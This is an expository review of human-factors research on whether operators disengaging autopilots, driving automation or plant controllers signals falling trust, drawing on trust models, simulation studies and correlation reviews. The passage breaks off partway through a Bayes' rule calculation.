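# Switching off an autonomous system as a sign of falling operator trust, and the part played by predictability and transparency

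## Trust, reliance and the act of switching off

People who supervise autonomous systems, such as aircraft autopilots, self-driving functions in cars and automatic controllers in industrial plants, can usually switch the system off and do the work themselves. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this disengagement and often interpret it as a sign that the operator's trust in the system is low or has just fallen. This interpretation is attractive because nobody can observe trust directly, but a computer can log every disengagement.

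Between 2021 and 2023, the Canadian company Ribbit tested a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. On flights with a safety pilot aboard, the pilot monitored the aircraft and could disengage the autopilot to fly manually. Wang, Hou and colleagues reported in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) that the pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch during takeoff. If the nose dipped just after lift-off and the pilot pressed the switch, what could an observer conclude about the pilot's trust?

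The crews' accounts suggest that pilots sometimes switch off the autopilot because they distrust it, but also for other reasons. A sudden nose-down movement raised the pilots' stress and made them distrust the system, even when the movement was safe. But a test pilot also sometimes chose to taxi by hand, at low speed and with little at stake, out of impatience with an autopilot that accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot would. A log that recorded only who had control would not distinguish between the two cases.

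Nobody asked the crews about trust at the time of these flights. Three engineers and two pilots later reviewed the videos and flight data and estimated how much the crews had trusted the system, using the number and timing of the disengagements among other clues. The trust ratings therefore can't be used to test whether disengagements reflect trust, because the raters assumed that they do.

### Trust as an attitude

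Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the usual definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, meaning that they stand to lose something. The agent can be a person or a machine. Both uncertainty and vulnerability are necessary. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, notes that when they are absent, certainty and control take the place of trust. A pilot in a simulator has little to lose, so leaving the autopilot on is weak evidence of trust. Experimenters try to address this by giving participants a stake in the outcome, such as a bonus for running a simulated pasteurisation plant well.

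Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance, which means leaving the system in control, as a behaviour. They borrowed this distinction from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who described a sequence in which beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller and intends to use it may still not do so, for example because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

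Reliance also differs from compliance, which means acting on a system's recommendations or warnings. A pilot relies on the autopilot by letting it fly, and complies with a terrain alarm by climbing when it sounds. Disengagement is the opposite of reliance, and Kohn and colleagues list it among the behavioural measures of trust as "intervention" and "takeover". Researchers often weigh trust against self-confidence, the operator's belief that they can do the task by hand, to explain whether the operator or the system ends up in control.

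Recent work on AI makes the same distinction between attitude and behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as the user's subjective attitude and reliance as something an observer can see. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do. However, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, observes that many studies of system performance define or measure trust as reliance or compliance. If trust just means reliance, a disengagement shows low trust by definition, and the observer learns only that the pilot switched the system off.

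Lee and See sort the information behind an operator's trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance covers what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. Process covers how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. A safety pilot, for example, might have watched the autopilot hold the centreline on earlier takeoffs (performance), understand how it changes its control rules between the ground roll and the climb (process), and know that Ribbit built it for airports with runways (purpose).

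Trust that rests on only one of these three bases tends to be fragile. If a pilot trusts the system only because of its good record, a dip of the nose damages the whole basis of that trust. A pilot who also understands how the control rules change may see the same dip as normal. The order in which people acquire the three also varies. Some researchers expected trust in machines to start from predictable behaviour and mature into something like faith, as it seems to between romantic partners. Lee and See cite an experiment by Muir and Moray that found the reverse. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with faith, and predictability came to matter later.

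Trust can be too high or too low for the system in question. It is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See call the excess overtrust and the shortfall distrust, and their use of "distrust" is narrower than the everyday one. A pilot with very little trust in a very bad autopilot does not distrust it in their sense; the pilot is simply right. So even if a disengagement does show that trust was low, somebody still has to check the machine before concluding that it was *too* low. (The National Academies raise a further complication, which is that distrust may be a separate attitude and not just the bottom end of the trust scale.)

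An operator's trust can also be limited to one function or one moment. A pilot may trust the autopilot in cruise but not in the last seconds of a landing. Lee and See consider this specificity good because the system's abilities also vary by function and moment. Switching off the autopilot during landing is therefore evidence only about the pilot's trust in it for landing.

### From the attitude to the switch

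The model that researchers most often use to connect trust with behaviour was developed to explain when one person at work will take a risk on another, rather than to explain trust in machines. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) propose that trust depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, together with the trusting person's general propensity to trust. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and a person takes a risk only by acting on it. For example, a supervisor who trusts an employee takes a risk by giving that employee an important account.

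Whether willingness leads to action depends partly on perceived risk, which Mayer and colleagues define as what the person thinks they could gain or lose in the situation, apart from their opinion of the other party. They proposed that the person takes the risk if their trust exceeds the perceived risk, and declines if it falls short. The outcome then affects the person's view of the other party, and the cycle starts again.

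Suppose a pilot's trust in the autopilot is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the perceived risk in calm air is 0.4. The pilot leaves the autopilot on. A gusting crosswind then raises the perceived risk to 0.7, and the pilot takes over, although trust is still 0.6. An observer who concluded that the pilot had lost trust would be wrong. Even if the model is correct, switching off the autopilot shows only that trust was lower than the situation required.

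Neither switching a system off nor leaving it on proves whether the operator trusts it. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a coworker they don't trust, because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for any harm. Control systems and a lack of alternatives can produce behaviour that looks like trust. Similarly, an operator may leave automation on because their employer insists on it.

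The model needs some adjustment to fit an autopilot, because Mayer and colleagues restricted it to parties whom people perceive as acting with a will of their own. Kohn and colleagues find that ability applies easily to machines, but integrity and benevolence much less so, and they treat performance, process and purpose as the version suited to automation. Lee and See also dispute the wording, classing "willingness" as an intention, which is one step nearer to action than an attitude. The dispute makes little difference here, because on both accounts the act comes after trust and depends partly on something else.

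The impatient pilot on the taxiway is a harder case, because the pilot wanted the controls even though perceived risk was low and trust was fairly stable. Wang and colleagues handle this by letting impatience raise the threshold that trust must exceed. This preserves the comparison between trust and the threshold, but if any motive can raise the threshold, no disengagement could count as evidence against the model.

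### What the word "disengagement" covers

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the terms that most later authors use for good and bad reliance. They define use as the voluntary activation *or disengagement* of automation, so switching a system off is part of normal use. Misuse is overreliance. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the people who work with the automation.

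Lee and See give cases of misuse and disuse from ships and factories. After an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This was misuse, because the crew should have disengaged the system. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

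Disuse means repeatedly leaving off a system that would have helped, so it can only be identified over many flights. A pilot who takes the controls for ten seconds to steer round something, then hands them back, may think no worse of the autopilot afterwards. Even switching it off and flying the remaining hour by hand may be a response only to that day's weather. What the pilot does after switching off the system therefore matters as much as the decision to switch it off. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which deals with drivers of partly automated cars, includes re-engagement as a separate step that affects how drivers then see the automation and the conditions around it.

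Never switching a system on is different from disengaging it, because the operator may have no experience of the system. Any lack of trust must then come from the system's reputation, from similar machines or from a cautious temperament, so trust can't have fallen in response to what the system did. Manual taxiing in the Ribbit tests is hard to interpret because the pilot ends up steering whether they taxied by hand from the start or took over halfway along the taxiway.

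In a system-initiated shutdown, the automation hands back control without the operator asking. In the driving framework, cars shut their automation down when the monitoring system classed the driver as inattentive, when the driver broke the speed limit, or when conditions went beyond what the automation could handle. These shutdowns may well lower a driver's trust afterwards, but they are not evidence of how much the driver trusted the system before. A data set that mixes them with operators' own disengagements will overstate how often people rejected the system.

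Treating automation as either "on" or "off" is a simplification. Lee and See point out that automation often combines many modes and that people can rely on it to different degrees. A pilot, for example, can take back control of altitude and leave heading to the autopilot. Lee and See kept the simple version because it makes misuse and disuse easier to discuss, and most research on disengagement makes the same simplification.

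### Predictability, transparency and teams

Perceived predictability, the operator's sense that they can tell what the system will do next, is one of two impressions that affect the decision to keep a system on. Schuff and Adel (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, treat it as distinct from both trust and understanding, and they found that it can differ from how well people actually predict the system. Its place in Lee and See's older scheme is a little unclear, because their text lists predictability under performance while their summary table puts one earlier author's "predictability" under process.

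Predictability is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. The boss is predictable, but nobody wants to deliver the news. An autopilot that dips the nose after every lift-off is also predictable, and a pilot might switch it off because they know it will do this.

Perceived transparency is the operator's sense that they can see what the system is doing, why, and how sure it is. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, distinguishes two meanings of "transparency" in engineering. In "seeing-through", the machine becomes invisible and a remote operator feels directly present at the scene. In "seeing-into", the meaning used here, the machine shows its actions, its reasons and its next step. Many authors treat transparency as a property of the display. *System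 Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, for example, quotes Chen and colleagues, who define it as how well an interface lets an operator grasp an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. A busy pilot may take in none of what such an interface shows, which is why "perceived" matters. Perceived transparency also overlaps with perceived predictability, since a display that shows the next step gives the pilot something to predict from.

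So far the setting has been one operator with one machine. In a human-autonomy team, people and autonomous systems have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, found 76 empirical studies that met a similar definition, which also requires the machine to govern itself to some degree. However, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, found no consistent definition across the field. Wang and colleagues describe the Ribbit tests as teaming, though a safety pilot watching a single autopilot looks more like what Kohn and colleagues call an operator-automation dyad.

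Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, compare an autopilot with a drone wingman. A pilot treats even a very sophisticated autopilot as part of the controls, and sets a heading much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil if a drone replaced the human wingman on a dangerous mission. The autopilot does a narrow job that the pilot can easily check, whereas the pilot has to believe that a wingman will help when needed. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) places many of the problems where the human's and the machine's decision loops meet, since each observes, orients, decides and acts, perhaps at very different speeds.

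*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) summarises earlier automation research, according to which people who work in a team with a machine need to be able to observe, predict and direct it. Switching the machine off is a blunt way to direct it, and the consequences depend on whether the operator can take over its work. A pilot can disengage an autopilot and fly by hand, but cannot fly an autonomous wingman's aircraft as well as their own. The pilot might therefore keep a wingman they barely trust because the alternative is to have none.

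## Why a disengagement is read as distrust

An operator who switches off an automatic system has to do its work by hand. The usual argument for reading a disengagement as distrust is that operators therefore weigh their trust in the system against their confidence in themselves. They are also reluctant to change from one mode of control to the other, so if an operator switches to manual control, self-confidence must have exceeded trust by more than that reluctance.

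Kohn and colleagues class intervention, their term for disengagement, as the behavioural opposite of reliance. They take the idea that operators dislike switching between automatic and manual control from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray ran in the early 1990s. They conclude that an operator who intervenes must distrust the system enough to overcome a "hesitancy barrier". In one of their examples, an automated parking system, drivers' interventions correlated with how much they distrusted it. Even so, Kohn and colleagues count intervention as risk-taking behaviour in Mayer's sense and not as trust itself.

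### The rule and an example

The argument fits into one inequality:

SC − T > b

SC is the operator's self-confidence, T is their trust in the system, and b is their reluctance to switch, all measured on the same scale at the same moment. An operator who has left the system in control takes over when the inequality holds.

A hypothetical plant operator rates her self-confidence at 7 out of 10 and her trust in the automatic controller at 6. Her reluctance to switch is 2. She thinks she would do the job slightly better herself, but she leaves the controller on because the gap between her self-confidence and her trust is only 1. Then a fault lowers her trust to 4. The gap is now 3, which is more than her reluctance, so she takes over. Her required trust, the level she needs in order to leave the controller on, is her self-confidence minus her reluctance to switch, or 5.

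Trust can fall a long way before anyone sees a change. If the operator's trust had started at 9, it could have dropped to 5 without the operator taking over. A colleague with the same self-confidence and reluctance but a starting trust of 5.1 would take over after losing a fifth of a point. The log would record only the colleague's disengagement, although the operator had lost far more trust.

The same inequality can hold without any loss of trust. If the operator's trust stays at 6 but a good week of manual practice raises her self-confidence from 7 to 9, the gap is again 3 and she takes over. "Distrust" is a poor description of her attitude here. What follows from the rule is only that trust was low *relative to* self-confidence, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Kohn and colleagues draw. (The subtraction also assumes that a 7 for trust and a 7 for self-confidence stand for equal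 amounts, which nobody can check directly.)

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, built a computational model around this comparison. They define the operator's preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. An operator using the automation switches to manual control when the preference drops below −θ, and one in manual control switches back when it rises above +θ, so the threshold θ plays the same role as b. Between the two limits, operators stay in their current mode. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore be in different modes just because they started in different ones. For example, if self-confidence is 7, trust is 6 and the threshold is 2, an operator who started in automatic control stays there, while one who started in manual control would need trust above 9 to hand control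 back.

In the model, trust also changes gradually. Leaving out random variation, each new value is

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n)

where n counts the steps, B is the operator's current belief about how capable the automation is, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how fast trust follows belief. Suppose trust is 9 and a continuing fault convinces the operator that the automation deserves a 3. If s is 0.5, the value that Gao and Lee took from an earlier study of a similar task, trust goes to 6 and then to 4.5. It passes the required level of 5 on the second step. If s is 0.25, trust goes to 7.5, 6.4, 5.5 and 4.9, and the operator takes over on the fourth. Anyone who dated the loss of trust from the switch would place it three steps too late.

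Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who had run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 38 trials of four minutes each. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between automatic and manual control, depending on the experimental condition. In the condition used to compare settings, a threshold of 0.27 gave a fit of 79%. Without a threshold, the simulated operators switched modes constantly and the fit fell to 6%. With a threshold of 0.7, they never revised their first choice and the fit fell to 4%. The real operators had mostly spent a whole trial in one mode. These results are good evidence that something keeps people in their current mode, though Gao and Lee chose the threshold partly because it fitted the data.

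In the simulation, use of automation rose along an S-shaped curve as trust increased relative to self-confidence, rather than jumping at a threshold. By Gao and Lee's equation for the curve, an operator whose trust equals their self-confidence has about a 61% chance of using automatic control. If self-confidence exceeds trust by 0.5, on a scale where capability runs roughly from 0 to 1, the chance is about 11%. A takeover never becomes certain, however large the gap, and operators sometimes take over even when their trust is higher than their self-confidence.

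The rule predicts takeovers from an operator's attitudes, but an observer has to infer the attitudes from the takeovers, and how much a takeover proves depends heavily on how often people disengage for other reasons. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 trials the gap between self-confidence and trust exceeds the operator's reluctance to take over, and the operator takes over in 90 of them. In the other 900 trials the operator also takes over 90 times, for unrelated reasons. The rule would predict behaviour correctly in 90% of trials of either kind, yet only half of the 180 takeovers would show that trust was low relative to self-confidence.

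### Faults and trust in the pasteurisation plant

Most of the evidence for the rule goes back to Lee and Moray's own simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the design of the experiment Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, the experimenters introduced a fault that stopped a pump from responding accurately. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked properly and fell by much more after each fault.

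The drop did not happen all at once. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral dissertation covering four experiments with the plant, found in the first of them that both transient and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. A regression on the current trial alone can't capture this. Lee and Moray had started with such a regression, which related trust to the plant's performance and to whether a fault was present. They then moved to a time-series model, in which earlier trials count as well. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write it as

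T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t. P is performance, which Lee and Moray measured as the plant's total output divided by its total input, and F records whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, the three φ terms set how much the previous trial affects current trust, and a(t) is random disturbance.

A fault that occurs only on trial 26 affects trust on that trial through A₂F(26). On trial 27 the pump works again, but the fault still affects trust through the term for the previous trial's fault and through φ₁, which carries over part of the previous trial's trust. A perfect trial 27 therefore doesn't restore trust to its earlier level. An operator who takes over on trial 28 might be responding to a fault that ended two trials earlier, and an investigator who looked only at the pump's behaviour on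 trial 28 would find no cause.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why trust should be a simple weighted sum of these things. They also doubt that it applies outside the experiment, where someone would first have to define performance and faults for the new setting. That is easy for a plant with one product but would be much harder for an autopilot, where a bumpy but safe takeoff could count as good or bad performance. The performance and fault terms have some psychological support, since Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

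### Predicting the choice of control

The 1992 time-series model predicts trust but not how operators act on it. Lee's second experiment added ratings of self-confidence. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. Lee and Moray made this case in a 1994 article with the same title as the dissertation. These percentages are high for behavioural research and are the main reason so many later researchers adopted the comparison of trust with self-confidence.

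However, the comparison doesn't fully explain the use of automatic control. Gao and Lee report that in the 1994 model this use also depended on how much the operator had used automatic control before and on individual biases. An operator who has run the pump by hand for ten trials will probably do so on the eleventh, and a model that includes past use can predict this with little information about trust. The dependence on past use does support the premise that people are reluctant to switch.

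An operator's bias needs to be measured independently of the switching it is used to explain, because a bias estimated from that switching can be made to fit almost any pattern. In Lee's third experiment, which replicated the second under different fault conditions, the biases in the time-series model corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. This is some independent evidence for the bias, which seems to be a real trait that researchers could measure beforehand. Few control rooms or cockpits collect that information, and Parasuraman and Riley warn that large individual differences make it hard to predict whether people will use automation.

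In the fourth experiment, operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. A fall in trust too small to cause a disengagement may therefore still be detectable from how often the operator looks at the automation.

### Reluctance in one direction

The rule uses a single value of b, which treats switching from automatic to manual control as just as hard as switching back. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) found a difference between the two. Operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances made manual control difficult. Most continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure of the plant.

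Engaging the automation took as many keystrokes as giving a manual command, so Lee and Moray ruled out effort as the explanation and concluded that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control. If they were right, it takes less to make an operator disengage than re-engage, so a disengagement is weaker evidence of distrust than a single value of b would suggest. A long spell of manual control afterwards is even weaker evidence, because the bias alone may explain it.

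The two situations were not equally severe, though. Operators whose automatic controller could not work at all had little choice but to switch to manual control, whereas those struggling with manual control could keep trying. Ordinary reluctance to change modes would produce some of the same asymmetry, even without a preference for manual control. That reluctance is less able to explain why people continued with manual control until the plant failed. Perhaps they still trusted themselves more than the automation, or perhaps they were too busy with the disturbance to reconsider, and their switching behaviour would be the same either way.

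Gao and Lee later found that operators of the simulated plant leaned towards *automatic* control instead, and they cite Lee and Moray's 1994 article as showing this too. Kohn and colleagues, however, cite Lee and Moray's work from the same year for a bias towards manual control. The lean in Gao and Lee's data probably arose at least partly because every trial began in automatic mode, so operators who disliked switching would have stayed there. The evidence is fairly consistent for a reluctance to change modes, but not for a general preference for manual control.

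Another reason to stay in manual control is lack of information. With some systems, the operator can judge how well the automation works only while using it. Gao and Lee give the example of a photocopier's automatic sorter, and contrast it with an air traffic controller's radar, whose performance the controller can watch without acting on it. In their simulation, operators stopped using both kinds of automation when faults began. After the faults ended, those who could still observe the automation returned to it sooner, while the others could not tell that it had recovered. A driver who switches off a lane-keeping system because of one bad swerve similarly lacks information, since the system does nothing observable while it is off.

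### Whether people make the comparison

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, tested the comparison on a much larger group, recruiting 155 undergraduates for the first of three experiments. The students ran a simulated warehouse, where they had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of its filling up while also matching the barcodes on packages. An automated aid flashed "DISPATCH" when it classified a truck as full, and made two errors in every 15 trucks. After working with and without the aid, participants chose whether to have it on for the next block of trials, once in an easy version of the task and once in a hard one.

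The results broadly follow the rule. Participants who declined the aid both times had far more self-confidence than trust in it. The gap was smaller among those who used it once and smallest among those who used it both times. In the third experiment, changes in this gap were also related to use of the automation.

But participants rated their trust and self-confidence only after making each choice and working through the block. Patton chose this order so that the questions wouldn't prompt people to think about trust when deciding. As a result, we can't tell from the ratings whether these attitudes came before the choice or after it. Someone who has just dispatched trucks without help for a block may feel more confident because of it, or may want to justify the decision. This objection applies less to Lee and Moray's experiments, which tracked ratings and behaviour over many trials.

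Average self-confidence in the warehouse was also higher than average trust, at roughly 6.4 against 5.4 on a ten-point scale. If people simply followed the higher of the two, most should have turned the aid down, but between 55% and 60% turned it on. Patton cites a similar exception from Wiczorek and Meyer, whose participants did not always work manually even when they trusted themselves more than the automation. A suitable value of b could explain these cases, but it is hard to justify when the participants had just worked in both modes and had no established one to leave. It seems more likely that the aid appealed to them for reasons that neither rating measured.

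Research outside the pasteurisation plant, reviewed by Patton, also supports the premise about reluctance: people who can choose among several levels of automation tend to settle on one and keep it. In a study by Harris and colleagues, participants with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers, partly because switching took them less mental effort. Gao and Lee also expect the threshold to be higher when a decision is important, complex or risky, because people deliberate for longer. So b varies with the person, the training and the occasion. A novice's disengagement may therefore indicate a larger gap between self-confidence and trust than the same act by an expert, who switches easily.

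### Free choice and a working alternative

The inference also requires that the operator was free to choose. Gao and Lee's participants could change modes at any time during a trial, and only their results depended on it. Workplaces often allow less choice. Lee and See observe that trust matters less in stable organisations that run on fixed procedures. If a manual tells the crew to disconnect the controller whenever a certain alarm sounds, the disconnection shows that the alarm sounded and the crew followed the manual.

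Operators may also not be free to switch a system off. Kohn and colleagues note that intervening is more feasible when workload is low, and that busy people may leave a system on because they have no attention to spare. An operator whose self-confidence is well above their trust might then do nothing, contrary to the rule, and an observer counting disengagements would overestimate the operator's trust.

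The next requirement is a working manual option. Bainbridge (1983), on industrial process control, points out that taking over and stabilising a process requires manual skill, and that finding the fault requires cognitive skill as well. Experienced operators move a process from one level to another more smoothly and with fewer actions than inexperienced ones. Someone who monitors an automatic plant may also be told to call a more experienced colleague instead of taking over.

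An operator may therefore leave the controller on even when they trust it little. Suppose a trainee's trust in the controller is 3, their self-confidence is 4 and their reluctance to switch is 2. Their self-confidence exceeds their trust by only 1, which is less than their reluctance, so they leave the controller on or pick up the telephone. An expert with the same trust but a self-confidence of 8 would already have taken over. A supervisor comparing their logs might wrongly conclude that the trainee trusts the controller more.

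### Confidence and competence

Operators also have to judge their own ability, and often misjudge it. In Patton's warehouse study, participants matched 93% of packages correctly in the easier version of the task and 81% in the hard version, and the share of trucks they dispatched on time fell from 63% to 57%. Their average self-confidence in dispatching trucks by hand fell only from 6.55 to 6.33, which was not a statistically significant difference. Patton also cites research in which people were overconfident, especially in difficult tasks, and a study by Riley in which self-confidence influenced the use of automation but did not reflect actual competence.

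Manual skill seems to matter little to whether people use automation. Riley found no correlation between how accurately people worked by hand and how much they used automation. In a route-planning experiment by de Vries and colleagues, participants who had done badly by hand were no more likely than others to use the automatic planner. If people knew their own ability and acted on it, the worst performers should have been the most likely to use it.

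The rule still holds when operators misjudge their own skill, because SC stands for the confidence they feel, whether or not it is justified. A disengagement by an overconfident operator still suggests that trust was low relative to self-confidence, but it doesn't show that the automation, or the operator's trust in it, is at fault. An operator might rate their own ability at 8 when it deserves a 5, and give the controller a trust rating of 5.5, which is exactly what it deserves. With a reluctance of 2, they take over and do the job slightly worse than the controller would have. The error was in their self-confidence, so an engineer who responded to the disengagement by trying to raise their trust would be correcting the wrong attitude.

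Experience of manual control can correct such errors, but operators get that experience only by taking over. In the data that Gao and Lee used, self-confidence rose considerably when operators ran the plant by hand during automation faults. The order of experience also matters. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh found that people felt more confident if they had done a task by hand before doing it with automation, which under the rule should make them use automation less. But Patton's participants who started by hand went on to choose the automated aid more often, perhaps because doing the job unaided had taught them how much help they needed.

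## How closely disengagement matches what operators say about their trust

If operators switch off autonomous systems because they distrust them, those who report less trust should do so more often. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed experiments that measured both trust and "dependence", meaning using automation or acting on its advice. The average correlation across people was low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

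For an earlier review in his dissertation, Patton found 14 articles on trust and dependence and averaged their correlations, giving more weight to larger samples. The average was 0.15, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Trust therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence (0.15 squared). Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. One article gave a significant correlation for reliance but no figure for a non-significant one, so the true average may be slightly lower.

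Few of these correlations concern switching a machine on or off. Of the 25 that Patton lists for dependence, 19 are about reliance or compliance, which often means agreeing with an aid's all-clear or with its alert. The other six are about use, and four of those are negative. Weighted by sample size, the six average about 0.04, but they come from only about fifty people, so they are weak evidence for or against a link between trust and use. The highest correlation in the review, 0.71, comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six participants. If trust and use were unrelated, a correlation of that size would still turn up roughly one time in ten in a group that small.

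Imprecise measurement is part of the reason the relation is weak. When a questionnaire and a count of behaviour both contain random error, the correlation between them is lower than the correlation between the things they measure. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by √(c₁ × c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. If these were 0.7 for the trust rating and 0.5 for the behaviour, an observed correlation of 0.15 would become 0.25. Even corrected, trust would account for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour.

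Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe the effect on trust as more than twice as large, and found a correlation of 0.45 between trust and compliance in their own experiment. Trust and dependence moved in the same direction, which gives some support for inferring one from the other. But if they also fall at different rates, a fault that badly damages trust will cause only a modest rise in disengagements, and an engineer who counted disengagements would underestimate the damage.

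### Differences between people and changes within one person

How often operators disengage a system can correlate only weakly with their trust ratings across a group, even if each operator's disengagements closely follow changes in their own trust. In a hypothetical example, one pilot usually rates their trust in an autopilot at 8 out of 10 but disengages it twice a flight because they enjoy flying by hand. After a software fault, their trust falls to 6 and they disengage it four times a flight. A colleague usually rates the same autopilot at 5 and never disengages it, but after the fault their trust falls to 3 and they disengage it twice a flight. The first pilot disengages the autopilot more often despite trusting it more, but both pilots disengage it two more times per flight when their trust falls by two points.

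Ranking pilots by trust from their disengagements requires a correlation across people, and the evidence for one is poor. Treating a disengagement as a sign that a particular pilot's trust has *fallen* requires that pilot's disengagements and trust to be related over time, which Patton's average of 0.15 doesn't test.

Patton lists three correlations across people from Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant experiment, published in 1992, and all are around −0.2. By contrast, Lee and Moray's later model of operators over time explained most of the variation in the use of automatic control, although trust was only one of its variables.

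The most direct recent evidence on changes within the same people comes from a driving simulator study, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025). Forty people rode in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway while they could watch YouTube. On one drive the weather was sunny and the system highly reliable. On another there was heavy rain, the car sometimes swerved slightly towards the lane marking, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well the drive went. Eight times per drive, the experimenters asked them to rate their trust in the system at that moment from 1 to 7. Average trust fell from 5.72 on the sunny drive to 3.77 in the rain, while average manual takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32.

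This is the pattern we would expect if disengagement tracked trust. Everyone did the sunny drive first, but Ebinger and colleagues point out that practice usually increases trust, so the order should have worked against their result. The rain, the swerves and the threat to their pay are a bigger problem, because they gave drivers reasons to take over even if their trust had stayed the same. The published comparison is also between group averages, so it doesn't show whether the drivers who lost the most trust were the ones who took over more.

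*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants' behaviour changed but their trust ratings did not. The analysis covered 80 participants, who judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated aid's answer, and then gave a final answer. For half of them, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, and for the others it fell by the same amount. Holland and colleagues measured dependence as how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it contradicted theirs. Dependence tended to rise with the improving aid and fall with the deteriorating one. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant on its own. Trust, which participants rated every ten trials, stayed flat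 in both groups.

One explanation is that participants could partly see the right answer themselves. An aid that is right half the time will often contradict an answer the participant has good reason to be sure of, while an aid that is always right contradicts them only when they are wrong. Participants would therefore change their answers less often with the poor aid, even if their general opinion of it never changed. Similarly, a pilot might disengage an autopilot more often because it makes more visible mistakes to correct, without revising their trust in it.

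Trust also did not predict automation use in a study of trained pilots, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). In the study, 17 US Army aviators did four simulated tasks at once, such as tracking a target and handling communications. They could switch automation on or off for each task, and filled in a trust questionnaire after each of four five-minute trials. Neither these ratings nor their general propensity to trust automation predicted how long they left it on, which Ranes and colleagues call a "belief-behavior gap".

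Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the published analysis doesn't separate changes within each aviator from differences between aviators. The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. Five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference, and if so, they may have had little reason to change how much they trusted it.

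The evidence that an individual operator's disengagement varies with their stated trust is mixed, though it is better than the evidence for a relation across operators. Of these three recent experiments, only the one by Ebinger and colleagues counted manual takeovers, and those takeovers had another plausible cause.

### What an observer can infer from one disengagement

Bayes' rule puts a number on how strongly a single disengagement points to low trust. It gives the probability that an operator has low trust, given that they disengaged the system:

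P(low | D) = P(D | low) × P(low) / [P(D | low) × P(low) + P(D | other) × P(other)]

D stands for a disengagement during a fixed period, such as a flight, and "other" stands for operators whose trust is not low. The calculation depends on how common low trust is, how often operators with low trust disengage, and how often other operators do.

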